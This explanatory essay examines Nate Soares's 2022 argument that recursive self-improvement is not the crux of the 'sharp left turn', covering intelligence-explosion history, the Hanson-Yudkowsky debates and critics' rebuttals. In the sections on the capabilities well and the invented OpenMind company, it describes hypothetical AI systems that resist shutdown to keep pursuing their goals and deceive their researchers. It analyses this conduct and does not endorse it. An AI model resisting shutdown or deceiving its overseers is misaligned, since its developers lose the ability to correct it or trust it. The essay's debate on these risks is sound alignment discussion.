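# Nate Soares on recursive self-improvement and the sharp left turn

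## What Soares said in June 2022, and the terms he used

Nate Soares is an American AI researcher who in June 2022 was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the earliest writers to argue at length that machines smarter than humans could end human life. For years the institute's best-known argument concerned recursive self-improvement, in which an AI gets better at building AI, uses that gain to improve further, and becomes far more capable than humans. In June 2022 Soares defended that argument but said his own pessimism did not depend on it. He thought the main technical danger was what he called the "sharp left turn".

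Both ideas concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, unlike a program that only plays chess. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend and accepts their correction, including a decision to switch it off. Generalization is how far what a system learned in training carries over to new situations. A model trained to add only three-digit numbers generalizes well if it can also add seven-digit ones. The sharp left turn is the point where an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond training but its alignment does not. Such a system might solve bioengineering problems it had never practiced, but lose its trained willingness to let people shut it down.

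### The self-improvement loop

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems make further improvements. People have improved their tools for millennia, but Yudkowsky points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that farming, science and computers never let them enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve the system that produced them, which is what would make the process recursive.

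People use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) loosely. The online discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* includes a distinction between a "hard" form, in which a model's architecture changes while its memories and goals stay the same, and an "easy" form, in which one model trains another from scratch. Some people also count Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a partial early case because it writes most of the code that goes into improving it. MIRI's early picture was much narrower and centered on a seed AI, a small, well-understood AI designed to take over the work of improving itself. A seed AI is one route to RSI, but a huge, opaque neural network that did good AI research would be another, and much of the later dispute comes from people treating seed AI and RSI as the same idea.

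The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than they could, and those machines would design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term, nicknamed FOOM, now means rapid growth of machine intelligence far past the human level, driven by self-improvement. Good thought the explosion was unquestionable, while Yudkowsky treated it as an open quantitative question of whether an AI that reinvests its gains in further gains gets enough return to keep the process going.

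Soares made the question concrete with a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by causing fissions. Applied to AI, k is the average number of further improvements each improvement makes possible, and the process sustains itself when k is above 1.

Yudkowsky's example is the first self-sustaining human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started on 2 December 1942 in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. For that pile k was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before the team shut the reaction down. Fermi had time to watch because some of the neutrons were delayed. Fission releases most of its neutrons at once (the "prompt" ones), but about 0.6% emerge later, when short-lived fission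 products break down. For prompt neutrons alone, k was 0.9946, so the reaction would have died away without the delayed ones. They raised k just above 1, and the reaction could grow only as fast as they emerged. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

That is a 1,200-fold difference in speed at the same value of k. So k determines whether growth sustains itself, and the length of a round determines how fast it goes. The same would hold for an AI. A round of improvement that requires a new chip factory takes years, while one that consists of rewriting software may take very little time.

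Whether k is below or above 1 may make little difference in a single round, but it makes a large difference over many. If we start with one improvement and k stays fixed, the first round yields k further improvements, the second k², and the nth kⁿ. At k = 0.9, the rounds shrink, and the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 improvements, including the original. At k = 1.1, the rounds grow slowly at first, and the tenth yields fewer than three improvements. The fiftieth yields about 117, bringing the total to nearly 1,300. Holding k fixed is a large assumption, since easy improvements may run out, or early improvements may make later ones easier.

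Yudkowsky sets out three cases, each with the argument that someone might give for it.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so an AI that spends work w on improving itself gains only about log(w). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), which is barely more. If w is 1,000,000, the first return is about 13.8, and reinvesting it adds only about 0.000014. In this world, even a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would change little, and copies of it would not be worth building.

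When k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially, which suggests that k is a little over 1 for civilization as a whole. On this view, AI becomes part of that process without disrupting it, and no single system contributes more than a small fraction of total progress. Growth speeds up, perhaps enormously, but across the whole economy and slowly enough that people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky associates roughly this view with the economist Robin Hanson, though he says Hanson had not confirmed the description. In 1998, Hanson forecast that the world economy would double every one to twelve months.

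The third case, where k is far above 1 even on short rounds, is the intelligence explosion itself. Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution, which he thinks did not need exponentially more selection to turn one hominid species into a cleverer one. An AI that could also rewrite its own algorithms and buy or steal more hardware should improve faster than humans ever did. By the time the quick gains ran out, it would be able to design molecular machines and, with them, much faster processors.

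Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence for the third case. He remarked that uranium atoms are not intelligent, and that the three cases are points on a spectrum that combines several separate variables into one. The comparison also understates the danger he worries about, because an AI might well work around an obstacle, whereas a pile of bricks does not try to push the control rod back out.

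Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow, smooth or sudden. In 2013 Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" as a name for the third case, including self-improvement. By 2021 the term had a looser meaning. In its guide to a series of conversations from late that year, MIRI describes his hard takeoff view, without mentioning self-improvement, as the expectation that AGI will take people by surprise and move very quickly to capabilities that could save or destroy the world. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, held the opposing "soft takeoff" view that the essential technology already existed and would have steadily greater effects as developers gave it more computing power. By 2021, then, people could state the disagreement about speed without mentioning RSI.

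### Ngo's objection

Soares wrote the June 2022 post in response to a complaint he kept hearing. He attributes it first to Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and says he had heard it twice more in the previous month or so, in conversations with people at OpenAI and at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization. In Soares's rough paraphrase, Ngo had asked why on earth Yudkowsky had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and whether this wasn't a sign of poor reasoning about AGI.

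Ngo's own wording, from chat sessions that Soares moderated in September 2021, was narrower and arguably harder to answer. On 8 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky were arguing about consequentialism, by which Yudkowsky meant the search for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Yudkowsky thought this was dangerous in any powerful system. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky relied on the idea too heavily, and said his earlier claims about RSI had gone wrong in a similar way, in that they "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". Yudkowsky answered that it might feel that way to someone who hadn't understood the abstraction. Soares thought the remark worth pursuing, and noted afterwards that the criticism had been going around for some time.

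When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion on 14 September, Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing had put too much weight on the clean idea of optimization applied to itself and too little on how such ideas get messier in the real world. In particular, he thought Christiano had made a strong case that AI would make substantial progress before any takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement.

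Yudkowsky conceded a different mistake. He had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to gain power and missed a boring one, that developers could get results by applying vast amounts of computing to a problem. He said his arguments about RSI remained true of their own subject, but other things happened first. Ngo replied that this sort of argument rests on an unstated premise that nothing else will come along and make the abstraction much less relevant, and that with this premise included, the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky accepted the point about the premise. Ngo concluded that anyone who had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have put less confidence in RSI as a guide to AGI and its risks. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was misreading the old arguments. He said he had always presented RSI as a way for an AGI to go much further once it was capable enough,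 not as the way to reach human-level generality.

So Soares's paraphrase turns a complaint about how much MIRI trusted the idea of RSI into one about how much time it spent discussing it. This matters for judging his reply, because a history of whom MIRI was arguing with can explain why its staff talked about RSI so often, but does less to show that they gave the idea the right weight in their forecasts.

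### The three texts

The sentence "recursive self-improvement is not the crux of the sharp left turn" is a summary of two posts and a comment, each of which supplies a different part. Soares did not write that sentence in June 2022. A crux is a belief that would change one's conclusion if one changed one's mind about it.

The first post, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, appeared on 12 June. Soares outlined it, his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger expanded the outline, and Soares edited the result, which opens with a warning that the tone felt defensive to him. They argue that the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve to heights far above the human level, and was never "expect seed AI". They call recursive self-improvement "a correct argument" for this conclusion. Most of the post defends MIRI's record on the ground that the argument answered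 the mistaken views of its time.

One passage makes catastrophe less dependent on RSI. If the first AGI's mind is complicated and messy enough, it might work out how to kill everyone with molecular machines before it works out how to improve itself. Soares and Bensinger describe this as the big change of view of the preceding decade. They now thought people might fumble their way to an AGI that can do extraordinary things without much self-improvement first, though they still saw a decent chance that self-improvement plays an important early part. The post doesn't mention the sharp left turn or say anything about alignment failing to generalize. From this text alone, a reader would correctly conclude that Soares stood by RSI.

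The word "crux" comes from the comments below. Christiano had written a long reply, mainly objecting that Soares seemed to rule out a "normal, boring" world where AI speeds up research gradually and alongside human researchers. Soares agreed that he did not expect that world, and added that he did not think RSI was "a crux for me on that front". He was referring to the shape of AI progress. Alignment came up only indirectly, because Christiano was puzzled that Soares dismissed work on aligning present-day systems. Soares wrote that his alternative view was "not particularly founded on RSI" and that he expected sudden shocks like the one that set humans apart from other animals. RSI would make such a shock bigger, but it might come too late to matter, since a huge opaque model is harder to improve from the inside than a clean one. His median guess was still that some self-modification would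 be involved. He also allowed that he or Yudkowsky might in the past have conflated the threshold for RSI with other thresholds, and apologized for the confusion. He was traveling at the time and had only skimmed Christiano's comment, so his phrasing should not be taken too precisely.

The second post, *A central AI alignment problem*, followed on 15 June. It too began with Soares, as part of a longer draft; Bensinger rearranged it, added some text and posted it on his behalf, and Soares remarked that he was not terribly happy with it. The post introduces the sharp left turn and argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. RSI comes up only in the fourth footnote, where an imaginary reader asks whether the turn is just RSI under another name, and whether Soares had not said elsewhere that RSI need not play a central role before human extinction. "I'm not talking about recursive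 self-improvement," he answers. He says RSI is one way to take the turn, and could happen, but he means "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. As in the post three days earlier and in the reply to Christiano, he treats RSI as possible but denies that it has to happen before AI becomes dangerous.

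## Why MIRI had stressed recursive self-improvement

AI may be able to become dangerous without recursive self-improvement (RSI), but Soares and Bensinger say MIRI long stressed RSI because of the people it was arguing with. By their account, most people around 2008 ignored AGI, thought it could not rise far above the human level, or thought that even if it did, the world would keep growing at its usual rate. RSI was an answer to the last two groups because, if Good's argument holds, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level or continue at the human pace.

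They name two opponents. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to continue indefinitely, even after AGI could contribute to AI research. In their summary, Robin Hanson held that human power lies in culture, so superintelligent machines could not outstrip the rest of humanity.

Soares joined the field in 2013 or 2014, so he relies on his reading of the record for 2008. He can vouch for the years just after, when people were still telling MIRI that AGI was impossible or would naturally be good. He partly sympathizes with the complaint that MIRI should have skipped such obvious points and written for a better-informed future audience. But he thinks the points may seem obvious now largely because earlier writers argued for them.

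### What Hanson disputed

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both rounds. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the cycle until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

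Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart foresaw much, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason a small team of AIs would be different.

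Yudkowsky answered that the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He said he focused mostly on this and a few related factors, and that they explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. So RSI was Yudkowsky's reason for expecting one project to pull ahead of everyone else, as well as his rebuttal to people who thought AI would stall.

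Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated this in 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had (Hanson 2011, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). Yudkowsky opened by separating his view from Kurzweil's, which fits Soares's account. He said an intelligence explosion needs only enough progress to produce the AI, not an accelerating trend beforehand. Hanson granted that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should work on the possibility, but thought the chance small. He compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because of everything already in it. He argued that a cleverly designed AI would lack most of what human heads contain, just as a better-planned city in the desert would lack what keeps people in New York. Yudkowsky thought perhaps ten more major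 insights would be enough to build a mind.

However, Hanson did not think machines would stay near the human level. He expected them eventually to hold most of the world's intelligence. When an audience member asked whether someone could take over the world with a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future, Hanson said he had no doubt of it.

This supports an objection that Paul Christiano made below the June 2022 post. Christiano said that Hanson accepted that AI would eventually improve itself, and doubted only that this would be as fast or as local as Yudkowsky expected, or that it would come first. As Christiano recalled *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expected computer emulations of human brains to come first, followed within a few years by stranger AI systems that could double their own productivity in weeks. Soares replied that the order matters a good deal in choosing between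 hypotheses. He added that AI so far had not looked like what he understood Hanson to predict, though he might have misunderstood Hanson.

Soares has a point about the forecasts, since AI trained from scratch has come well before brain emulation. But he misdescribes Hanson's view. Hanson claimed that no single AI would outstrip everyone else, including all the other machines, which is compatible with machines as a whole leaving humans far behind.

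### The "conservative" argument and AlphaGo Zero

Soares and Bensinger call RSI a "super conservative" argument for the claim that AI will eventually go far beyond human culture, meaning that it assumes little about what ordinary engineering can do. Someone who doubts that human engineers could build a vastly superhuman AI directly might still accept that they could build one able to take over the engineering. If AI passes humans sooner and by simpler means, the conclusion still holds, and the argument was more conservative than it needed to be. They think AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, bore this out.

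The reasoning comes from Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017). AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, had a single neural network, while the previous AlphaGo had one to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. It used four of Google's specialized chips and did not learn from human games. It played against itself, looked ahead from each position, and used the results to improve the network's estimates of which moves would win. It reached a superhuman level after three days.

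Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson had stressed accumulated knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI to need components from many companies, but AlphaGo Zero was a simple system from one laboratory. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, just because people had improved and simplified the design. Yudkowsky wrote, "You don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM."

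Hanson didn't see how AlphaGo Zero could be much evidence about his dispute with Yudkowsky, which had been about whether one AI could outdo the rest of the world across the whole range of economic tasks. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as sorting and linear regression. He thought AlphaGo Zero had added one more, and that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed game and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

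AlphaGo Zero showed that AI could surpass human knowledge of Go, and that progress could be very fast. It is weak evidence for RSI, because people made the improvements to its design. Yudkowsky acknowledged that most of his case for FOOM in the debate had been about self-improvement, and that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. He argued that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position, and so even further from Hanson's. AlphaGo's progress is some evidence that AI can quickly surpass humans, but the RSI argument for that conclusion remained untested.

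Soares and Bensinger also date the vindication to 2016, the year the original AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. That version learned from human games, so it is a poor example of AI doing without human culture, and the 2017 programs are much better ones.

### What Soares concedes

Soares thinks it is silly to criticize MIRI for talking about RSI, but fair to say that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might go. In 2003, he writes, deep learning didn't work and nothing else worked very well either. It was reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence first and could then write a seed AI. This was Yudkowsky's top guess before the deep learning revolution, though Soares doubts that Yudkowsky was ever certain of it. Researchers instead produced a lot of intelligence by comparatively brute-force methods while gaining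 little understanding of it.

Soares says MIRI began to take deep learning much more seriously in 2013. He recalls that at a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, he put the chance that deep learning would go all the way to AGI at 10–40%. He believes that he and Yudkowsky changed their minds more than many of their peers after AlphaGo. But he gives more credit to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, whose early, narrow predictions came true.

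On 19 and 23 June 2022, commenters linked to the post in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk. The post gives both sides some support. It defends the old argument, but Soares also admits that deep learning was a large part of what Yudkowsky failed to foresee, which people need to know when deciding how far to trust him as a forecaster.

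### Seed AI as a plan

Soares and Bensinger discuss seed AI as something Yudkowsky expected. A reader who reviewed the post on LessWrong objected that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had also intended to build it. The reviewer quotes the Institute's website from about 2006, where it sought funding for a "long-term project to create recursively self-improving AI".

Other records also show the Institute's focus on self-improvement. Yudkowsky's early announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, listed seed AI first among the subjects the Institute was analyzing, ahead of "Friendly AI", its term for AI with benevolent goals. *SIAI’s Short-Term Research Program*, a post by a skeptical potential donor, quotes the Institute's blog from 2007. The Institute was then planning to experiment with existing AI systems that rewrite their own source code and to develop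 mathematics for analyzing more advanced ones.

The reviewer also cites the 2011 debate, and the transcript supports the claim. Yudkowsky told the audience that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team adds some deep new insights to what other scientists have published and works in its basement until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion. He joked that the Institute could have called itself the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions" and that there would be no windows in the basement. The joke is weak evidence of a plan, but in a video that went online the same year he said directly that his job was to figure out how to build a friendly AI and then to build one.

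People disagree about how long this remained the plan. Wei Dai, who had argued against it since 2004, describes it in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) as still MIRI's plan around 2013. A commenter who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade instead remembered its priorities as technical alignment research, building up a research field, and improving the judgment of important decision-makers. In an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy (Open Philanthropy, 2013), Yudkowsky said the work didn't necessarily have to happen in MIRI's basement.

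MIRI therefore both argued from RSI and planned to build an AI capable of it. The reviewer overstates the disagreement by claiming that Soares and Bensinger say MIRI did not think seed AI especially likely, when they say it was Yudkowsky's top guess. But Soares and Bensinger leave out MIRI's intention to build it. This is a serious omission in an account of MIRI's motives, because a group that hopes to build a self-improving AI has reason to study RSI whatever its opponents believe. That intention also strengthens Ngo's complaint, because an organization that raises money to pursue one route to AGI relies on that route far more than a debater who uses it only to show that AI could surpass humans.

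The 2011 debate also helps explain Soares's admission, in the comments, that he or Yudkowsky may have conflated the threshold for RSI with other thresholds. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky expects one project to cross "the threshold for intelligence", as humans did and chimpanzees did not, and in the same sentence he turns to how its makers could then improve the AI. For a small, clean AI, the thresholds for intelligence and RSI might well lie close together, since a program that could reason about most things could probably also reason about its own short, intelligible code, but in a huge, opaque network they could be far apart.

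### Diminishing returns

Soares and Bensinger call the argument from recursive self-improvement correct but do not discuss the returns on self-improvement. DragonGod, a LessWrong user, objected that self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion only if the returns on reinvested intelligence increase over the relevant range, and that nobody had shown that they do.

In a simple model, the speed of self-improvement depends heavily on whether returns increase or diminish. Suppose an AI has ability I and improves at a rate proportional to Iʳ, and that its initial rate, if constant, would double its ability in a year. If r = 2, returns increase, and the AI becomes a hundred times as able in just under a year. If r = 1, growth is exponential and the same gain takes about 4.6 years. If r = ½, returns diminish and it takes 18 years.

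In this model, diminishing returns slow growth but don't end it, and constant returns are enough for exponential growth. The claim that AI will eventually go far beyond humans therefore doesn't require DragonGod's condition. The condition is a stronger objection to the claim that AI will do so rapidly, because a process that takes 18 years leaves people much more time to respond than one that takes a year. Returns could also fall much more steeply than in the third case, as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle".

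DragonGod also objected that even if each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier, each may have less and less effect on the outside world. DragonGod gave the example of prediction, arguing that the returns to greater accuracy in any one domain diminish exponentially. One commenter agreed that no one had publicly made a convincing case for increasing returns, but feared that making one would amount to explaining how to build the AI.

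DragonGod was not criticizing Yudkowsky's 2008–2013 writing in the context of its time, and in 2013 Yudkowsky had treated the returns from self-improvement as an open question. The objection would have been more damaging to MIRI's original plan, which needed a small AI to get large returns from improving itself.

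## How a sharp left turn could happen without self-improvement

In the 15 June post, Soares predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. He thinks it probably won't need training in its most impressive skills, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection ever favoring good rocket engineers. He also predicts that as its capabilities leap forward, its alignment will prove shallow. None of this requires the AI to redesign itself. Soares still has to explain why its abilities would carry over to new domains when its good behavior would not.

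### The capabilities well

Soares argues that different tasks teach an AI many of the same lessons. An AI that learns to play games, write programs and plan deliveries has to keep track of what is true, predict what its actions will do and notice when a plan is failing. These lessons help with almost any task, and Soares thinks they rest on a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies what happens when people pool their apples and divide them up. He uses the term "attractor well" to describe how AIs with quite different training move toward the same way of thinking.

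The well doesn't determine the AI's goal, which Soares calls a free parameter. Accurate beliefs and good planning are as useful for filling the universe with diamonds as for curing a disease, so an AI can improve its beliefs and planning without moving toward the goal its developers want. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about feedback, which the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects them. But if an AI has the wrong goal and still behaves well in every training situation, it makes no mistakes for training to correct.

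A more capable AI is also more likely to notice that almost any goal is easier to reach if it stays switched on, which gives it a reason to resist its developers. Its trained habit of accepting shutdown then gets in the way of its plans. Soares expects the AI to drop the habit, as a person drops a mistaken rule of thumb after learning to do the sum properly.

The claim about goals is the least secure part of this argument. Developers reward good behavior throughout training, which pushes the system somewhat toward the goals they want. The argument requires this push to be much weaker than the push toward competence. Soares gives reasons to expect that but no way to measure it.

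The first commenter below the post agreed that thinking accurately and pursuing goals coherently may both have a logical structure, but asked why an AI would learn to pursue goals coherently before, or around the same time as, it became superhuman at science. The commenter compared this expectation to that of someone before the industrial revolution who knew that matter and energy are equivalent, and concluded that people with enormous amounts of energy would soon be making enormous amounts of matter. If scientific ability comes well before coherent goals, developers might get years of useful research from AIs that don't try to avoid being shut down.

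The best reply comes from a later discussion between Soares and Holden Karnofsky. As Byrnes summarizes it, Soares thinks that open-ended research requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reflect on its goals and reinterpret them. Byrnes is undecided about this and would want to know more about how the AI learns.

### OpenMind

Soares illustrates the argument with an invented company, OpenMind. Its researchers train AI systems in many video games and simulations, and find it easy to make them pursue a goal described in English. In some games, certain characters represent the operators, and the systems learn to let those characters remove them from the game. In Minecraft, they learn to have little impact on their surroundings by not strip-mining the landscape. They also learn to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, as well as they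 answer other questions. The researchers conclude that alignment was easy.

Then the system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to persuade itself that bad situations were unlikely, and it keeps this habit because wishful thinking is a handicap whatever the AI wants. But it stops being willing to be shut down, and starts wanting to stay on and to deceive the researchers when that is useful. The two lessons had looked equally successful in training, so the researchers could not have told from their tests which one would last.

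The example makes the mechanism clear, but it isn't evidence for it, because Soares decided how the story ends.

### The human example

Soares's evidence is human evolution. Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success at spreading its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and this was enough to spread their genes. Even after their descendants became able to reason about genes, they kept eating and having sex for the same reasons, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

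The same history supports his claim that the turn doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Humans built machines that fly faster and higher and carry heavier loads than any animal can, and they did so without being able to redesign their own minds. In the comments on the 12 June post, Soares said that natural selection had pushed humans past thresholds that let some other process take over, and that this process was neither natural selection nor RSI.

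Humans show that a general intelligence can become far more capable than everything around it without improving its own design. Whether an AI will do the same, and whether its goals will diverge from its training objective as human goals diverged from reproductive fitness, depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution.

The first commenter on the 15 June post also made this point, arguing that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between AI and human evolution, so pointing to evolution doesn't help tell promising plans from hopeless ones. The commenter asked Soares which differences he thought were biggest, and whether raising a child was also a "real example of intelligence being developed". Soares acknowledges in the post that people can foresee problems and adjust their training, which natural selection could not do, but he doesn't pursue the comparison.

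In a follow-up in July 2022, Soares addressed the objection that natural selection never tried to align humans with genetic fitness, so a little cleverness might be enough to do better. He agreed that clever ideas might work, but guessed that success would take something closer to mastery. He said he could already see that the ideas he had considered would fail, and proposed exchanging lists of training methods some other time. The offer was fair, but it left the objection largely unanswered.

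Other critics think Soares has misread the human case. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell measures success by the number of copies of human genes and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. On this measure, the rise of human intelligence was a success for alignment. Cannell has a point about the outcome so far, and developers would care about outcomes too. But Soares's claim is about what people want, which could diverge further from what spreads their genes as technology changes. Byrnes notes that most countries now have birth rates below replacement level, and that if people explicitly wanted genetic fitness, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors.

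### The lowest threshold

If humans became dangerous to other species without RSI, an AI might too, though it might also become dangerous by improving itself. In the comments on his post with Bensinger, Soares wrote that what matters is the lowest of several thresholds: the one humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, the one for RSI in the AI's kind of mind, and perhaps others that nobody has foreseen.

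Suppose, for illustration, that ability falls on a single scale, with the human threshold at 10. A small, clean seed AI might be able to improve itself at 5, so RSI would come first. A large, opaque network might not be able to until 15, when it would already be dangerous. Soares expects something like the second case, because opaque minds are harder to improve.

This is a good reason to expect that an opaque AI will struggle to edit its own internals, but a weaker reason to expect RSI of any kind to come late. An AI can also improve AI the way human researchers do, by writing better training code, running experiments and training a successor. None of this requires understanding individual connections in a network. Christiano expected automated AI research to look like this. So the threshold for RSI might be fairly low even in a large, opaque model.

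Someone in the thread asked why Soares expected thresholds, and whether his whole case rested on the example of chimpanzees and humans. Another commenter replied that science often has moments when many things fall into place together, and that inventing a technology or founding a field is a bigger step than improving an existing one. One discovery can also open the way to others. The commenter added that humans didn't evolve separate mental equipment for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, yet all these fields appeared within a few decades or centuries. The commenter inferred that an AI able to do one science at a human level would have what it needed for the rest, so it might cross many thresholds at once.

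The point about general ability is persuasive, but the timing of human history partly counts against the rest of the argument. Humans 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours, yet modern science is only a few centuries old, so whatever separates human brains from chimpanzee brains did not produce physics and biology right away. Something else had to build up first, and it could have built up slowly even after humans crossed the important threshold.

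RSI is still one route to the turn and a way for an AI to gain more from it. It could also make alignment harder, because each round of improvement is another chance for the AI's goals to drift, possibly with no human checking the result. But the researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that self-improvement in an AI that starts out aligned would end badly only if its capabilities outran its alignment. The danger from RSI therefore depends on Soares's claim about generalization, which doesn't itself depend on RSI.

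### Culture as the cause of the human jump

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI. In most species, animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they learn. Humans also pass on some of their learning, through culture. Pope thinks this made human progress suddenly much faster, without a comparable jump in individual brainpower.

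Pope supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning reaches the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. AI developers put most of their computing into one large training run, rather than running billions of steps of learning and then deleting nearly all the results, so there is no huge store of wasted learning for an AI to start using.

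Pope also rejects the lesson about goals. He argues that evolution shaped the brain's reward system, and that each person then learns their own values over a lifetime. A modern person and a prehistoric one are therefore separate training runs of much the same system, rather than one system trained in one environment and released into another. The difference between them doesn't show what happens when a trained system meets a new situation.

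Soares had already accepted much of the account of culture. In the July follow-up, he considered the objection that each step of training could make an AI slightly more capable and slightly better aligned. He replied that he expected many of the capability gains to come from outside training, just as modern human abilities come largely from culture and textbooks rather than genes. He and Pope therefore agree that humans found a new source of capability, but disagree about whether AI will find another one that its developers' training does not control.

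Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AIs contribute to AI research, which is RSI, or deliberately gather new data to learn from. He thinks both would be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study beforehand. If Pope is right about evolution, Soares loses his main example of a turn without self-improvement, and any argument for a fast takeoff depends much more on RSI.

Byrnes answers that Pope looks at only part of what culture does. Progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. Language models share ideas very well, so Pope sees no large jump still to come. But Byrnes thinks the large jump will come when AIs can also judge ideas for themselves and accumulate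 the results indefinitely.

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree. Strong results in formal mathematics would not show that they can, because programs such as Lean check proofs with perfect reliability. Military strategy, philosophy and running a business have no such checker, so people have to rely on their own sense of what is plausible.

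In his comments, Byrnes separates this kind of learning from RSI. An AI that designs better AIs resembles early humans breeding cleverer children, but humans got from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains. This is the best defense of Soares's position against Pope, because it describes how an AI could go far beyond its training without anyone improving its design. The change doesn't have to happen overnight, and Byrnes guesses that it will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

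Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and replaces it with a story about a demigod called Ev. Ev designs the human brain's learning system and its innate drives, such as hunger and the dislike of pain. She stands for the programmers, who write an AI's learning algorithm and choose what to reward. Ev tests people in Africa 100,000 years ago, sees that they reproduce well, and leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, she is surprised to find ice cream, video games, birth control and drugs that suppress the appetite she gave people, because they invented these options after her tests. The story avoids Pope's complaint about evolution, but it leaves out the supervision that AI developers can provide after testing.

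### Whether alignment generalizes further

Millidge agrees that the comparison between alignment and capabilities is central, but reaches the opposite conclusion from Soares. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* argues that judging whether an outcome is good is much easier than bringing it about. When developers train a language model on human preferences, the part that scores its answers is often a small addition to a much larger network. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume it is bad, but uncertainty about how to act is harder to deal with.

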